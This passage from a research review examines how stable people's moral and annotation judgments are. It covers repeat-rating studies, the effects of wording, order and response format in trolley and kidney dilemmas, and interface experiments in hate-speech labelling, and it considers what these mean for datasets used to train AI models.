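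Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a thesis on the same data, measures how far people returned to their first answer more directly than these odds do. For each point that a rating moved in one interval, it tended to move 0.39 points the other way in the other interval. If people had only wavered around fixed views, the expected figure would be 0.5, because an unusually high rating in the second week raises the first change and lowers the second. If every change had lasted, the figure would be around 0. Most of the movement therefore looks temporary, though a minority of the changes may have been real changes of mind.

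Participants' own accounts did not explain the changes either. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. These people made about 17% of the rating changes between the first two weeks, so they changed their ratings hardly more often than anyone else. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking did not predict whose ratings would change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong caution that people are often wrong about why their judgments changed.

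### Dilemmas compared with other moral questions

Other moral questionnaires have repeat correlations similar to those for sacrificial dilemmas, even though philosophers designed the dilemmas to be difficult, which could make answers to them unusually unstable. For the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and 0.46 to 0.75 in another, both over about a month. *Moral expansiveness short form* reports 0.61 over five weeks for a questionnaire on how widely people extend moral concern. But these figures are for scores that combine several answers, which cancels out some of the inconsistency in individual answers.

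Rehren's thesis compares individual answers, using another team's data on 127 people who rated the moral statements in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times, such as the statement that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. Over two and a half years, 44% to 51% of the ratings changed and 13% to 20% crossed the midpoint of the scale, depending on the moral concern. Over the following year, 34% to 45% changed and 10% to 15% crossed the midpoint. Ratings of the dilemmas changed about as much in a week. The questions and samples differ, but if ratings change as much in a week as in a year, most of the change is probably short-term wavering rather than a gradual shift in people's values.

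Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from a similar study of 122 adults. Participants gave yes-or-no answers to five sacrificial dilemmas and answered them again at least eight days later. The correlation was again 0.66, but it was between each person's averages over the five dilemmas, so someone who switched from yes to no on one dilemma and from no to yes on another would count as perfectly consistent. In two further experiments, people made 32 judgments across eight contexts and largely kept their place in the ranking from most to least willing to sacrifice one person for several.

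Both conclusions can be true, since a person may generally favour saving the larger number and still change their answers on particular cases. The averages are stable enough for a psychologist studying that general tendency, but a dataset of moral ratings consists of answers about particular cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if researchers classified people by their answer to a single dilemma, about one in seven would be classified differently a week later.

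### Kidney patients over ten sessions

Asking people the same question twice can show that they waver, but it reveals little about how much each individual does. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected many more answers per person. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of the two studies had a final sample of 52 people and described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled, so a participant could judge the same pair 20 times.

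Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers that match that person's more common choice, so the minimum is 50%. Average stability was at least 99% on three pairs chosen to be easy, where over 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% on three pairs chosen to divide people. Individuals ranged from 50% to 100% on the divisive pairs, and only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. In the smaller study, of 19 people, only one pair clearly divided participants, and stability on that pair was 90%. The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range for controversial pairs, equivalent to about 82% to 90%.

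Participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the three divisive pairs, these answers took 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 to 10 seconds for usual ones, so haste is a poor explanation for the changes.

Close calls are a better explanation for why people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used the weights to score both patients in a pair. They did not ask participants how difficult they found each pair. People were more stable when the gap between the two scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43 on the divisive pairs). This is partly circular, because the choices used to estimate the weights included the repeated pairs, and someone who keeps switching between two patients will tend to end up with similar scores for both.

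*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from other pairs. It still found that people's choices were less stable when the options were close. The study used similar choices with eight features and included 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Slower responses were again associated with lower stability.

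### Wavering and difference in one pair of patients

One of Boerstler and colleagues' divisive pairs shows roughly how much of the disagreement between people could come from individuals changing their own answers. Patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one dependent and has waited seven years. Patient B could also work longer hours after the transplant but is overweight. Participants chose patient A in 63% of their answers, and average stability was 86%.

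A person who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will agree with themselves on about 76% of repeats. This is the chance of making the usual choice both times (0.86²) plus the chance of making the other choice both times (0.14²). Two randomly chosen people will agree about 53% of the time, since 0.63² + 0.37² = 0.53. People therefore disagree with each other 47% of the time and with themselves 24% of the time. By the equation above, wavering would account for about half of the disagreement between people, and differences in their usual choices would account for the other half.

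This calculation treats everyone as 86% stable, but roughly a third of the participants always chose the same patient and a few switched almost at random. Because the formula squares each person's stability, this variation raises average self-agreement. The standard deviation of stability was 14 percentage points, which adds 2 × 0.14², or 0.04, and brings average self-agreement to about 80%. Wavering then accounts for a little over two fifths of the disagreement.

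Memory, by contrast, could make judgments look more stable than they are. Participants who recognized a pair could repeat their earlier choice without thinking about it again, and with up to 20 chances to see it, some probably did. The true share of wavering would then be larger than the estimate. The calculation also counts a lasting change of mind halfway through the study as wavering.

Boerstler and colleagues made a broader comparison by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person in different sessions predicted the same choice for 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people did so for 73%. The real gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is probably wider than seven points, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions and so were more precise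 than the single-session models. Even for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule, single-session models predicted the same choice only 89% of the time.

### Raters who relabelled hate speech

The kidney choices resemble moral ratings but came from a psychology experiment. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested raters on an ordinary labelling task. Twenty-two German speakers who were fluent in English marked 96 short texts as hateful or not, using a brief definition that left room for their own views, and labelled the same texts again two to eight weeks later. Raters repeated their own earlier label 74.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.49), while different raters agreed with each other 64.2% of the time (a kappa of about 0.29).

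Half of the texts appeared in the other language the second time. Self-agreement was no lower for these texts (77%) than for the rest (72%). Individual raters' self-agreement ranged from 20% to 92%. The rater at 20% had reversed most labels, which suggests a changed understanding of the task more than ordinary inconsistency. Majority labels were more stable than individual labels and stayed the same for 88% of texts.

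The offensive language task in *Consistency is Key* gave similar results. Sixteen people labelled 50 texts twice, two weeks apart. The researchers had chosen these texts because earlier raters disagreed about them. The table compares three tasks. Wavering's share is people's disagreement with themselves divided by their disagreement with one another.

| What people judged | Same person agrees | Different people agree | Share of disagreement due to wavering |
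|---|---|---|---|
| One divisive pair of kidney patients | 80% | 53% | About 0.4 |
| Hate speech | 75% | 64% | About 0.7 |
| Offensive language | 74% | 68% | About 0.8 |

Wavering accounted for about a third of the disagreement on the sacrificial dilemmas and most of it in the two labelling tasks. These are rough estimates from small samples, and they assume that people answer independently each time, but wavering was a substantial part of the disagreement in every case. Surveys that collect each rating only once count all disagreement as differences between people.

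Raters also change their answers to non-moral questions. When the same 16 people judged whether one sentence followed from another, a task that supposedly has correct answers, they agreed with themselves only 73% of the time.

People also tend to be less consistent on items where they disagree with others. Across the hate speech texts, self-agreement correlated with agreement with others at 0.62, and the kidney pairs show the same pattern. Researchers who select borderline items, as Lee and colleagues did for *SQUARE*, are therefore likely to collect more cases where individual raters are unsure, as well as more where raters hold opposing views.

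Nobody has yet shown that comparing agreement between raters with each rater's own consistency can identify why people disagree about a particular item. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues propose that low agreement between raters who are each consistent indicates different perspectives, while low agreement on both measures indicates an ambiguous item or poor work. To test this, two researchers labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels had no significant relation to either measure. The test was weak because the two researchers often disagreed about the labels (kappas of 0.02 to 0.47).

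### What an unstable answer means

One possible explanation is measurement error. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise the possibility that people's moral judgments are stable but surveys measure them badly, perhaps because participants don't take outlandish stories seriously. But slips can't explain much of the inconsistency in choices between kidney patients. Careless clicking would also have affected the easy pairs, where people departed from their usual choice less than 1% of the time. The larger study also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

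Raters could still make a subtler error in close cases. Someone may have a settled view of how much waiting time matters relative to dependents but apply it imprecisely, so their answer varies when two options are nearly equal. If so, averaging their repeated answers would come closer to their actual view.

A person may also be undecided, seeing strong reasons for choosing either patient and finding one set more compelling on Monday and the other on Thursday. A forced choice gives her no way to say that she is torn. The slower responses and the link with close calls fit this explanation well, though they also fit imprecise weighing. Boerstler and colleagues add that some people may be indifferent. Someone who thinks both patients have an equal claim can pick either one without being inconsistent. Indifference is a less convincing explanation for the sacrificial dilemmas, because participants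 could answer "Neither", and those who changed sides moved by more than half the length of the scale.

Some raters may also have no settled view. A person who has never considered who should get a kidney may form a judgment only when asked, and it may depend on her mood, which feature she notices first or how the question is worded. Keswani and colleagues found some evidence for this. Of their 404 participants, 153 were unstable both in their answers to repeated pairs and in the weights they seemed to give the features. In three of four comparisons for this group, models trained on one session made more errors the later the session they predicted. This would not happen if these people's answers had only varied randomly around a fixed policy. An average of such answers describes how a person tends to respond, but she may not recognize it as her opinion, and some preference labels may not record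 a preference.

Other participants in the same study relied more and more on the feature they considered most important as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they believed, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers, or they may have been tired and taking a shortcut, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from records of choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

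The explanation for why raters change their answers matters less to anyone who treats ratings as evidence of what is right. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if someone says the surgeon should kill the patient and a week later says he should not, at least one of the answers is wrong. By the same reasoning, if there is a right choice, a person who makes their usual choice 86% of the time can be right at most 86% of the time. Instability does less damage on easy questions, where people rarely change their answers, but researchers also have less need for raters on those questions.

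## Experiments on wording, order and response format in moral judgment

Researchers could ask raters whether it is "acceptable" for the father to read the messages or whether it is "wrong", ask the question straight after one about a burglar, or show the scenario beside the one in which he asks his daughter first. People often change their answers when asked the same question again, and experiments in moral psychology show how much more their answers change when the same action is presented differently.

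Most of these experiments compare average answers. Few report whether agreement between participants rose or fell, though the published standard deviations often allow a rough estimate.

### Shifts that agreement figures miss

A change in the question can move every label without affecting agreement. If a new wording lowers every rating by a point, the raters match one another exactly as often as before. The shift turns into disagreement only when different raters get different versions. If half of them see each version, the two averages differ by $\delta$, and ratings within each version have variance $\sigma^2$, then the variance of all the ratings together is

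$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} = \sigma^2 + \frac{\delta^2}{4}$$

On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, a shift of 0.3 points raises the variance from 1.44 to 1.46, which would barely change alpha. A shift of a full standard deviation raises the variance by a quarter.

Typical shifts are well below that. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which researchers described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different groups read the two descriptions, their averages differed by half a standard deviation. The estimate fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results. By the formula above, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations adds about 1% to the variance, and one of 0.5 adds about 6%.

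The difference between groups can be small even when many individuals would change their answers. Suppose 60% of one group approve of an act under one description, and 50% of a second group approve under another. The share of people who would answer differently under the two descriptions could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested four kinds of framing effect within individuals. They concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

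Asking the same people has a drawback of its own, since ordinary wavering would have led some of them to switch answers anyway.

### "Wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy"

In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave 740 people in the United States 15 short stories about questionable behaviour, such as lying, incest, cannibalism and keeping quiet. Participants rated their agreement with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 to 9, with higher numbers meaning stronger disapproval. Each participant saw one of four words, such as "wrong", in every statement, and half saw "morally" before it.

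| Word | Average rating | Average standard deviation per story |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5.81 | 2.1 |
| Inappropriate | 5.80 | 2.3 |
| Forbidden | 5.59 | 2.5 |
| Blameworthy | 5.45 | 2.5 |

The choice of word explained about 2% of the variance in ratings. Adding "morally" made people slightly more accepting, lowering the average rating from 5.76 to 5.57. This was mainly because of two stories about disgusting eating habits, where the average fell from 4.09 to 3.37. Wording had no detectable effect on the stories about deceit or about a pedestrian who was or was not hit. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different moral terms.

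That conclusion concerns average ratings. The last column of the table suggests that wording had a larger effect on agreement. It averages the standard deviations that O'Hara and colleagues published for each story. Ratings of "wrong" had about a quarter less variance than ratings of "forbidden". The difference was largest for the story in which the pedestrian dies, where the standard deviation was about 1.0 for "wrong" and 2.3 for "forbidden". Participants may have been unsure whether "forbidden" meant forbidden by law, custom or morality, but this can't be the main reason for the difference, because "morally forbidden" had an average standard deviation of 2.4, hardly lower than the 2.5 for "forbidden" alone.

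Asking whether an act is right also differs from asking whether it is permitted. Walking past a collection tin may not be the right thing to do, but few people would forbid it. The slightly lower ratings for "forbidden" fit this distinction, but they don't show that any participant made it, since each saw only one of the words.

In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people responded to 24 dilemmas, with the question worded as either "Is it acceptable to…" or "Would you do…". A close relationship with the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than what they called acceptable. The number of people who would benefit did not affect responses to either question.

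*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, notes that earlier studies gave inconsistent results when they directly compared people's judgments of an action with their decisions about whether to take it. Studies that separate the influences on people's answers have found a clearer pattern, in which moral norms affect judgments more and a general preference for doing nothing affects decisions more. Depending on the dilemma, these two differences can cancel out in the average answer.

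### The order of the scenarios

The order in which scenarios appear can change ratings much more than a different adjective can. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) used five versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill several people unless someone intervenes and causes one other person's death. In the Standard version, an employee can redirect the train onto a track with one person on it. In Push, he can shove someone off a bridge into its path. The other three versions changed the details step by step between these two.

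Participants rated whether Karl should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). In a pilot study, 100 students each judged one version. In the main experiment, 50 people judged all five versions, half starting with Standard and half with Push.

| Version | Judged alone | Standard first | Push first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
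| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Standard | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

The average rating for Push was the same in both orders, while the average for Standard was 1.4 points lower when it came last. Of the 25 people who started with Standard, 17 favoured redirecting the train, but 17 of the 25 who reached it after the other four versions opposed doing so.

These groups were small. Among people who judged Standard first, 32% opposed redirecting the train, compared with 15% of the students in the pilot study, who had also seen no other version. Chance or a difference between the samples could account for that gap of 17 percentage points. The order effect was about twice as large, at 36 points.

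Starting with Push also nearly eliminated chance-corrected agreement, although the ratings of each version were no more spread out. The intraclass correlation for a single rater, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, is roughly 0.3 when people judged one version each, 0.2 when they began with Standard, and close to zero when they began with Push. Of the 20 people who opposed pushing at the start, 17 still opposed acting when they reached Standard. Because individuals judged the five versions more consistently, the average ratings hardly differed between versions, and the intraclass correlation is low when those differences are small relative to the spread of ratings within each version.

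Wiegmann and colleagues found the same asymmetry in earlier studies. In one, by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of people accepted diverting the train when that question came first and 78% when it came after the footbridge case, but acceptance of pushing stayed at 46% to 48%. People may feel a need to justify a prohibition, so someone who rejects pushing may settle on a principle, such as not killing innocent people, and then apply it to the later cases. Alternatively, pushing may provoke a strong emotional reaction that earlier judgments can't easily change. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

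O'Hara and colleagues found a similar but less absolute pattern in a much larger sample. Three of their 15 stories were trolley cases, which participants saw in one of two orders. Disapproval of diverting the train was about 1.0 points higher on the nine-point scale when the footbridge case came first. The increase was about 1.9 points for a version in which the side track loops back, so that the train stops only because it hits someone. Disapproval of pushing differed by about 0.4 points between the two orders. For these three stories, order explained about 8% of the variance, several times as much as the choice of moral term explained across the whole experiment.

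Using expert raters might not reduce order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and the general public. The order of the scenarios even influenced which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), they made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario, but this did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among participants who knew the trolley problem, reported having had a stable opinion beforehand, or claimed expertise on that specific issue.

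When every rater sees the same sequence, order effects bias the labels without showing up in the disagreement about each item. Giving each rater a different random sequence tends to average out the bias, but turns some of it into disagreement. In the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, two people who had seen the same order would disagree about Standard 44% of the time, compared with 50% in a group that mixed both orders equally. With random sequences but only three raters per item, the average would still depend partly on which sequences those raters saw.

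### Judging an action alone or beside another

People can judge an action by itself (separate evaluation) or while seeing another action (joint evaluation). Landy, Lemli and colleagues compared the two in a conference poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*. They wrote six pairs of stories, each with one story in which someone kills a person directly and brutally to save 100 others and one in which someone kills a person indirectly to save five. The 305 participants rated only the direct killings, only the indirect ones, or both on the same page. Higher ratings mean morally better, and standard deviations are in brackets.

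| | Direct killing, 100 saved | Indirect killing, 5 saved |
|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 0.13 (2.98) | 1.32 (2.68) |
| Judged side by side | 0.59 (2.87) | 0.50 (2.92) |

The change between the two conditions is statistically significant (p = 0.010), and the poster calls it a reversal. But the side-by-side difference is only 0.09 points, about 3% of a standard deviation, so the clear preference for the indirect killing disappeared without a clear preference for the direct killing replacing it. *Moral preference reversals* (2024), the published paper, reports the same kind of reversal both between groups and when the same people judged the stories in both ways. Its exact figures may differ from the poster's because it covers a somewhat different set of studies.

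The standard deviations hardly changed. Seeing both stories altered the average ratings but did not bring people closer together about either killing.

A common explanation is that some features are easier to judge in isolation than others. A brutal killing is disturbing on its own, but it is hard to judge how much saving 100 people improves an act without a smaller number for comparison. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, tested this idea on a less extreme subject. They described pairs of treatment programmes for an invented cancer. One programme in each pair saved a larger percentage of patients, and the other relieved a symptom such as chest pain or mouth sores. Participants saw the programmes either in pairs or one at a time, and rated how ethical each one was on a nine-point scale.

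When participants saw the programmes in pairs, the more effective ones averaged about 6.6 and the gentler ones about 5.5. When they saw them one at a time, both kinds averaged just under 6. Lemli and Landy had predicted that people would prefer the gentler programmes in that condition, but here too the preference disappeared without really reversing.

Joint evaluation may also have increased agreement in this study, but only about the more effective programmes. The average standard deviation of ratings for these programmes was about 2.0 when people rated programmes one at a time and 1.6 when they rated them in pairs. For the gentler programmes, it stayed at about 2.1. The researchers did not test this difference in agreement, and the sample was small. They excluded 123 of the 249 participants for failing a practice question in which one programme was better in both respects, but the main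 result was much the same with everyone included.

### When the options compete

Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found an apparently much larger effect with the trolley problem. One group could save three people by diverting a train onto a side track, where it would kill one person. Another could save five by opening a trapdoor that dropped a man in front of the train. A third group faced both emergencies at once and had time to flip only one switch.

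| Choice | Only option besides doing nothing | Both emergencies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the train, saving three | 75.5% | 18% |
| Drop the man, saving five | 41% | 45% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% or 59% | 37% |

Support for diverting the train fell by 57 percentage points, but much of this fall could occur even if everyone's judgments were consistent. In the third group, choosing to divert meant leaving five people to die on the other track. Suppose the 41% who were willing to drop the man would also divert the train if that were the only option. When both options are available, they should drop the man, because that saves five people instead of three. That would leave 34.5% diverting the train and 24.5% doing nothing. Only the remaining fall, from 34.5% to 18%, suggests that people judged diverting more harshly once they saw it beside dropping.

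Some participants may have decided that if dropping the man was wrong, diverting the train was wrong too. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that joint evaluation could polarize people in this way, pushing some towards saving the most lives and others towards doing no harm at all. The evidence for the shift towards doing no harm is mixed. Compared with diverting alone, the rise in doing nothing was just short of significance in the first experiment. In the second, it was significant when researchers asked what people would do but not when they asked what people should do.

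A third experiment avoided the competition between rescues by asking only how moral each action was. When people judged each action separately, diverting scored 6.0 out of 10 and dropping scored 5.0. When they compared the two directly on a scale from −5 to 5, they favoured dropping by an average of 0.45 points. This preference was small relative to the standard deviation of 2.16, but it was statistically significant, unlike the difference on Landy and colleagues' poster.

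Removing the option to refuse both choices also affects the result. In the second experiment, Barak-Corren and colleagues told participants to suppose that their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 people who had first chosen to do nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the train. Similarly, Berman and Kupor (2020) found that people may refuse a trade-off when they can avoid doing any harm but accept it when they must do some. Preference pairs usually force a choice too, so a rater who finds both responses unacceptable still has to pick one, which is then recorded as "chosen".

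The other options shown can influence how people judge an action, even when they have no bearing on it. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe an experiment by Shallow and colleagues in which participants rated pushing someone, diverting the train and doing nothing. The rating for doing nothing fell when diverting led to nearly as many deaths as doing nothing, and the rating for pushing fell when diverting led to nearly as few deaths as pushing.

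*Ethical choice reversals* (2024) examined a related pattern, the attraction effect, in which an option gains support after researchers add a similar but inferior one. Differences in how people ranked the options' features partly explained who showed the effect. Adding an option may therefore affect agreement between raters as well as the average, because people may disagree about whether the added option is clearly inferior.

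### Choosing, rating and filling in a number

Landy and colleagues also compared three response formats. In the choice format, participants picked the morally better of two killings. In the rating format, they scored both. In the matching format, they filled in a missing number to make the two killings equally right. If a participant answers that a direct killing would have to save 40 people to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five, the researchers infer that she would favour a direct killing that saves 100 over the indirect one.

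In one study, 134 undergraduates did the matching task and either the choice or the rating task, in sessions about two weeks apart. They favoured the direct killing that saved 100 people in 54% of pairs when choosing, 52% when rating and 86% when matching. Separate groups had shown similar gaps, with 92% for matching against 60% for choice, and 93% for matching against 53% for rating.

The matching format may overstate how many people hold this preference. Any answer below 100 counts in favour of the direct killing, and 100 is a large number next to the five already on the page. Someone who believes that no number of lives could justify the killing has no natural way to say so. The same concern applies to another result on the poster. Participants said yes in 4.0 of six stories on average when asked whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50. When asked how many lives would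 make the killing right, they gave answers that implied a yes in 5.6.

Response format can strongly affect raw agreement. If the percentages giving each answer were the same for every pair of stories, two people would agree about half the time when choosing or rating, and about 76% of the time when matching. Kappa would not necessarily be higher for matching, because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is higher when answers are lopsided.

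Lemli and Landy repeated the comparison with their cancer treatments. When different people used each format, they preferred the more effective programme in 57% of pairs when choosing, 62% when rating and 85% when matching. When 138 undergraduates used two formats at least 13 days apart, the figures were 46%, 42% and 59%. The gap between matching and choosing was about half as large.

In the second of these studies, averaged over the nine pairs of programmes, about 29% of participants favoured the more effective programme only when matching, and 17% favoured it only when choosing or rating. Nearly half of the participants therefore reversed their preference on a typical pair, although the averages differed by only 15 percentage points. The format can't explain all of these reversals. If ordinary wavering produced most of the 17%, it probably produced about as many reversals in the other direction.

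Participants who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking showed fewer of the predicted reversals (a correlation of −0.25), and those who trusted their intuition more showed slightly more of them (0.18). The format may therefore change how much people differ from one another as well as their average judgment.

There is only limited evidence that choosing and rating produce similar answers, which matters for developers who convert ratings into preference pairs. In their first study, Lemli and Landy could rule out only differences larger than 0.56 standard deviations, or about 17 percentage points. They also excluded every pair that a participant rated equally. The rater who gave both of the father's scenarios a 4 would have dropped out of the comparison, although a forced choice would have recorded a preference. Their results suggest that the two formats produce similar answers among people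 who express a preference, but do not show that the formats produce the same data.

These experiments also don't fully explain why matching gives different results. The consideration that gained weight was always the one expressed as a number, such as lives saved or survival rates. People may think harder about consequences when they have to work out a trade-off, or they may pay more attention to numbers when they have to answer with a number.

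To separate these explanations, Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (*Noticing Numbers or Noticing Negligence?*, 2024) asked participants how severely to punish people whose carelessness had caused harm, and varied whether the degree of carelessness or the amount of harm appeared as a number. The published version, *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?* (2026), also reports preference reversals in these judgments. Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues (*Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, 2024) found reversals between formats when they asked how strongly people believed that the killings were forbidden, permissible or required. The effect of format therefore extends beyond questions about what is morally right.

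### When people reconsider their answers

People remove some of these inconsistencies if they get a second chance to answer. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 participants judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They initially rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs, with an average gap of about one point. Some of these differences probably arose because participants wavered between answers.

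Participants then judged the cases again. Those who saw them one at a time reduced their inconsistency by 23% on average, and those who saw each pair side by side reduced it by 38%. A third group reviewed their earlier answers for consistency before seeing the pairs side by side. They reduced their inconsistency by 48%, but the difference from the second group was not statistically significant. Recognizing an inconsistency was neither necessary nor sufficient for removing it. Even when the two cases appeared together, participants left a quarter of the inconsistent pairs unchanged.

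*Fallible but improvable* argues from these results that researchers should not dismiss moral judgments as unreliable just because people's first answers are flawed. Reconsidered answers may be better evidence of what a person thinks. But a person can make two answers consistent by changing either one, including the one that was right. Consistent raters can also disagree with one another, since one may accept both cases and another may reject both.

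## Experiments on the annotation interface

Labelling projects differ from the questionnaires that moral psychologists use. A rater may label dozens or hundreds of items in a row, answer more than one question about each, and see an AI model's suggested answer before giving her own. Researchers have tested how such features change the labels, mostly with hate speech, offensive language and the quality of AI responses. None of these experiments asked raters how morally acceptable something was, so their results apply to moral ratings only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because, as *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports, survey researchers have found that wording and order affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts.

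### One screen or two

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, asked raters whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Raters labelled 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Order made little difference to how many tweets they labelled as offensive, which was 33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second. Perhaps raters who had already marked a tweet as offensive felt less need to call it hateful as well. A project that asks whether an AI response is rude before asking whether it is morally acceptable could see a similar order effect.

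Like the shifts in moral ratings, this shift would barely change an agreement figure. If it were the same for every tweet, giving half of the raters one order and half the other would raise disagreement by only about 0.3 percentage points, but the choice of order would change the number of hate speech labels in a dataset of 10,000 by about 730.

Kern and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and labelled up to 50 tweets. Each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels per question in every version. They then trained a separate model on the labels from each version, and the last two columns of the table show the models' accuracy.

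| What raters did | Offensive | Hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offence | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| For each tweet, offence and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offence for all | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
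| Offence for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

Raters again found more hate speech when asked about it first, but only by 1.4 percentage points when the questions alternated and 1.7 when they came in separate rounds. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference, which is hard to reconcile with the percentages. Even if all of the roughly 18,000 labels were independent, the statistic would be only about 2. Labels from the same rater are not independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

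Using a single screen had a larger effect, but in opposite directions in the two experiments. In the earlier experiment, raters who saw both questions together called 40.0% of tweets offensive, more than in either two-screen version. In the later one, they called 51.6% offensive, fewer than in any other version. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters may have ticked the first suitable box, "hate speech", and moved on, or that seeing the two categories together made the difference between them seem more important. They regret not testing a version with the boxes reversed, which would have helped separate these explanations.

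Together, the experiments show that the layout of a labelling task can shift the labels by several percentage points. They don't yet let a developer predict the direction of the shift.

### Models trained on each version

The majority label for a tweet often changed between versions. Alpha between versions was 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. But each version had its own raters, and two panels of three people would differ even if they used the same interface. If one rater's reliability is 0.3, for example, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.56 for the mean of three, so ordinary disagreement among raters could account for most of the differences in the hate speech labels.

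The trained models give clearer evidence. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an early and fairly small language model, on the unaggregated labels for 2,250 tweets. They tested each model on labels for the other 750 tweets, collected from all five versions, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The table reports balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

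For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels was the least accurate, though by only 0.02 to 0.03. Its predictions also differed from those of the other four models, with an alpha of 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among those four. One would expect this pattern if training averages out the quirks of individual raters but preserves a shift that the interface caused in all of them. For hate speech, no version stood out in this way.

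All the models tended to score lower on offensive language, and higher on hate speech, when the test labels came from the single-screen version. They did not do best on test labels collected with the same interface as their training labels. Because the source of the test labels affects scores, a developer who compares two models on test sets from different interfaces could mistake a difference between the interfaces for a difference between the models.

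Kern and colleagues found no version of the interface that was clearly best, and recommend using several within a project. This would make the labels less dependent on one design but would slightly increase disagreement among raters.

### The items a rater has just seen

Ratings also depend on what came earlier in the task. Beck's (2025) dissertation on labelling methods, *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that raters in the 2022 experiment found a tweet less hateful if it followed a more hateful one. Beck and colleagues later found that raters became slightly less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. This could help explain why raters in Kern and colleagues' experiment found less offensive language when they judged it in a second round, after judging all the tweets for hate speech.

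Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether consecutive answers were correlated in three existing datasets. They found that a poor item could either lower or raise the score of the next one. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), a rater who scored how subjective texts were described a similar effect. After several subjective texts in a row, she felt that she had begun to look for signs of objectivity and had scored the next texts as more objective than she otherwise would have.

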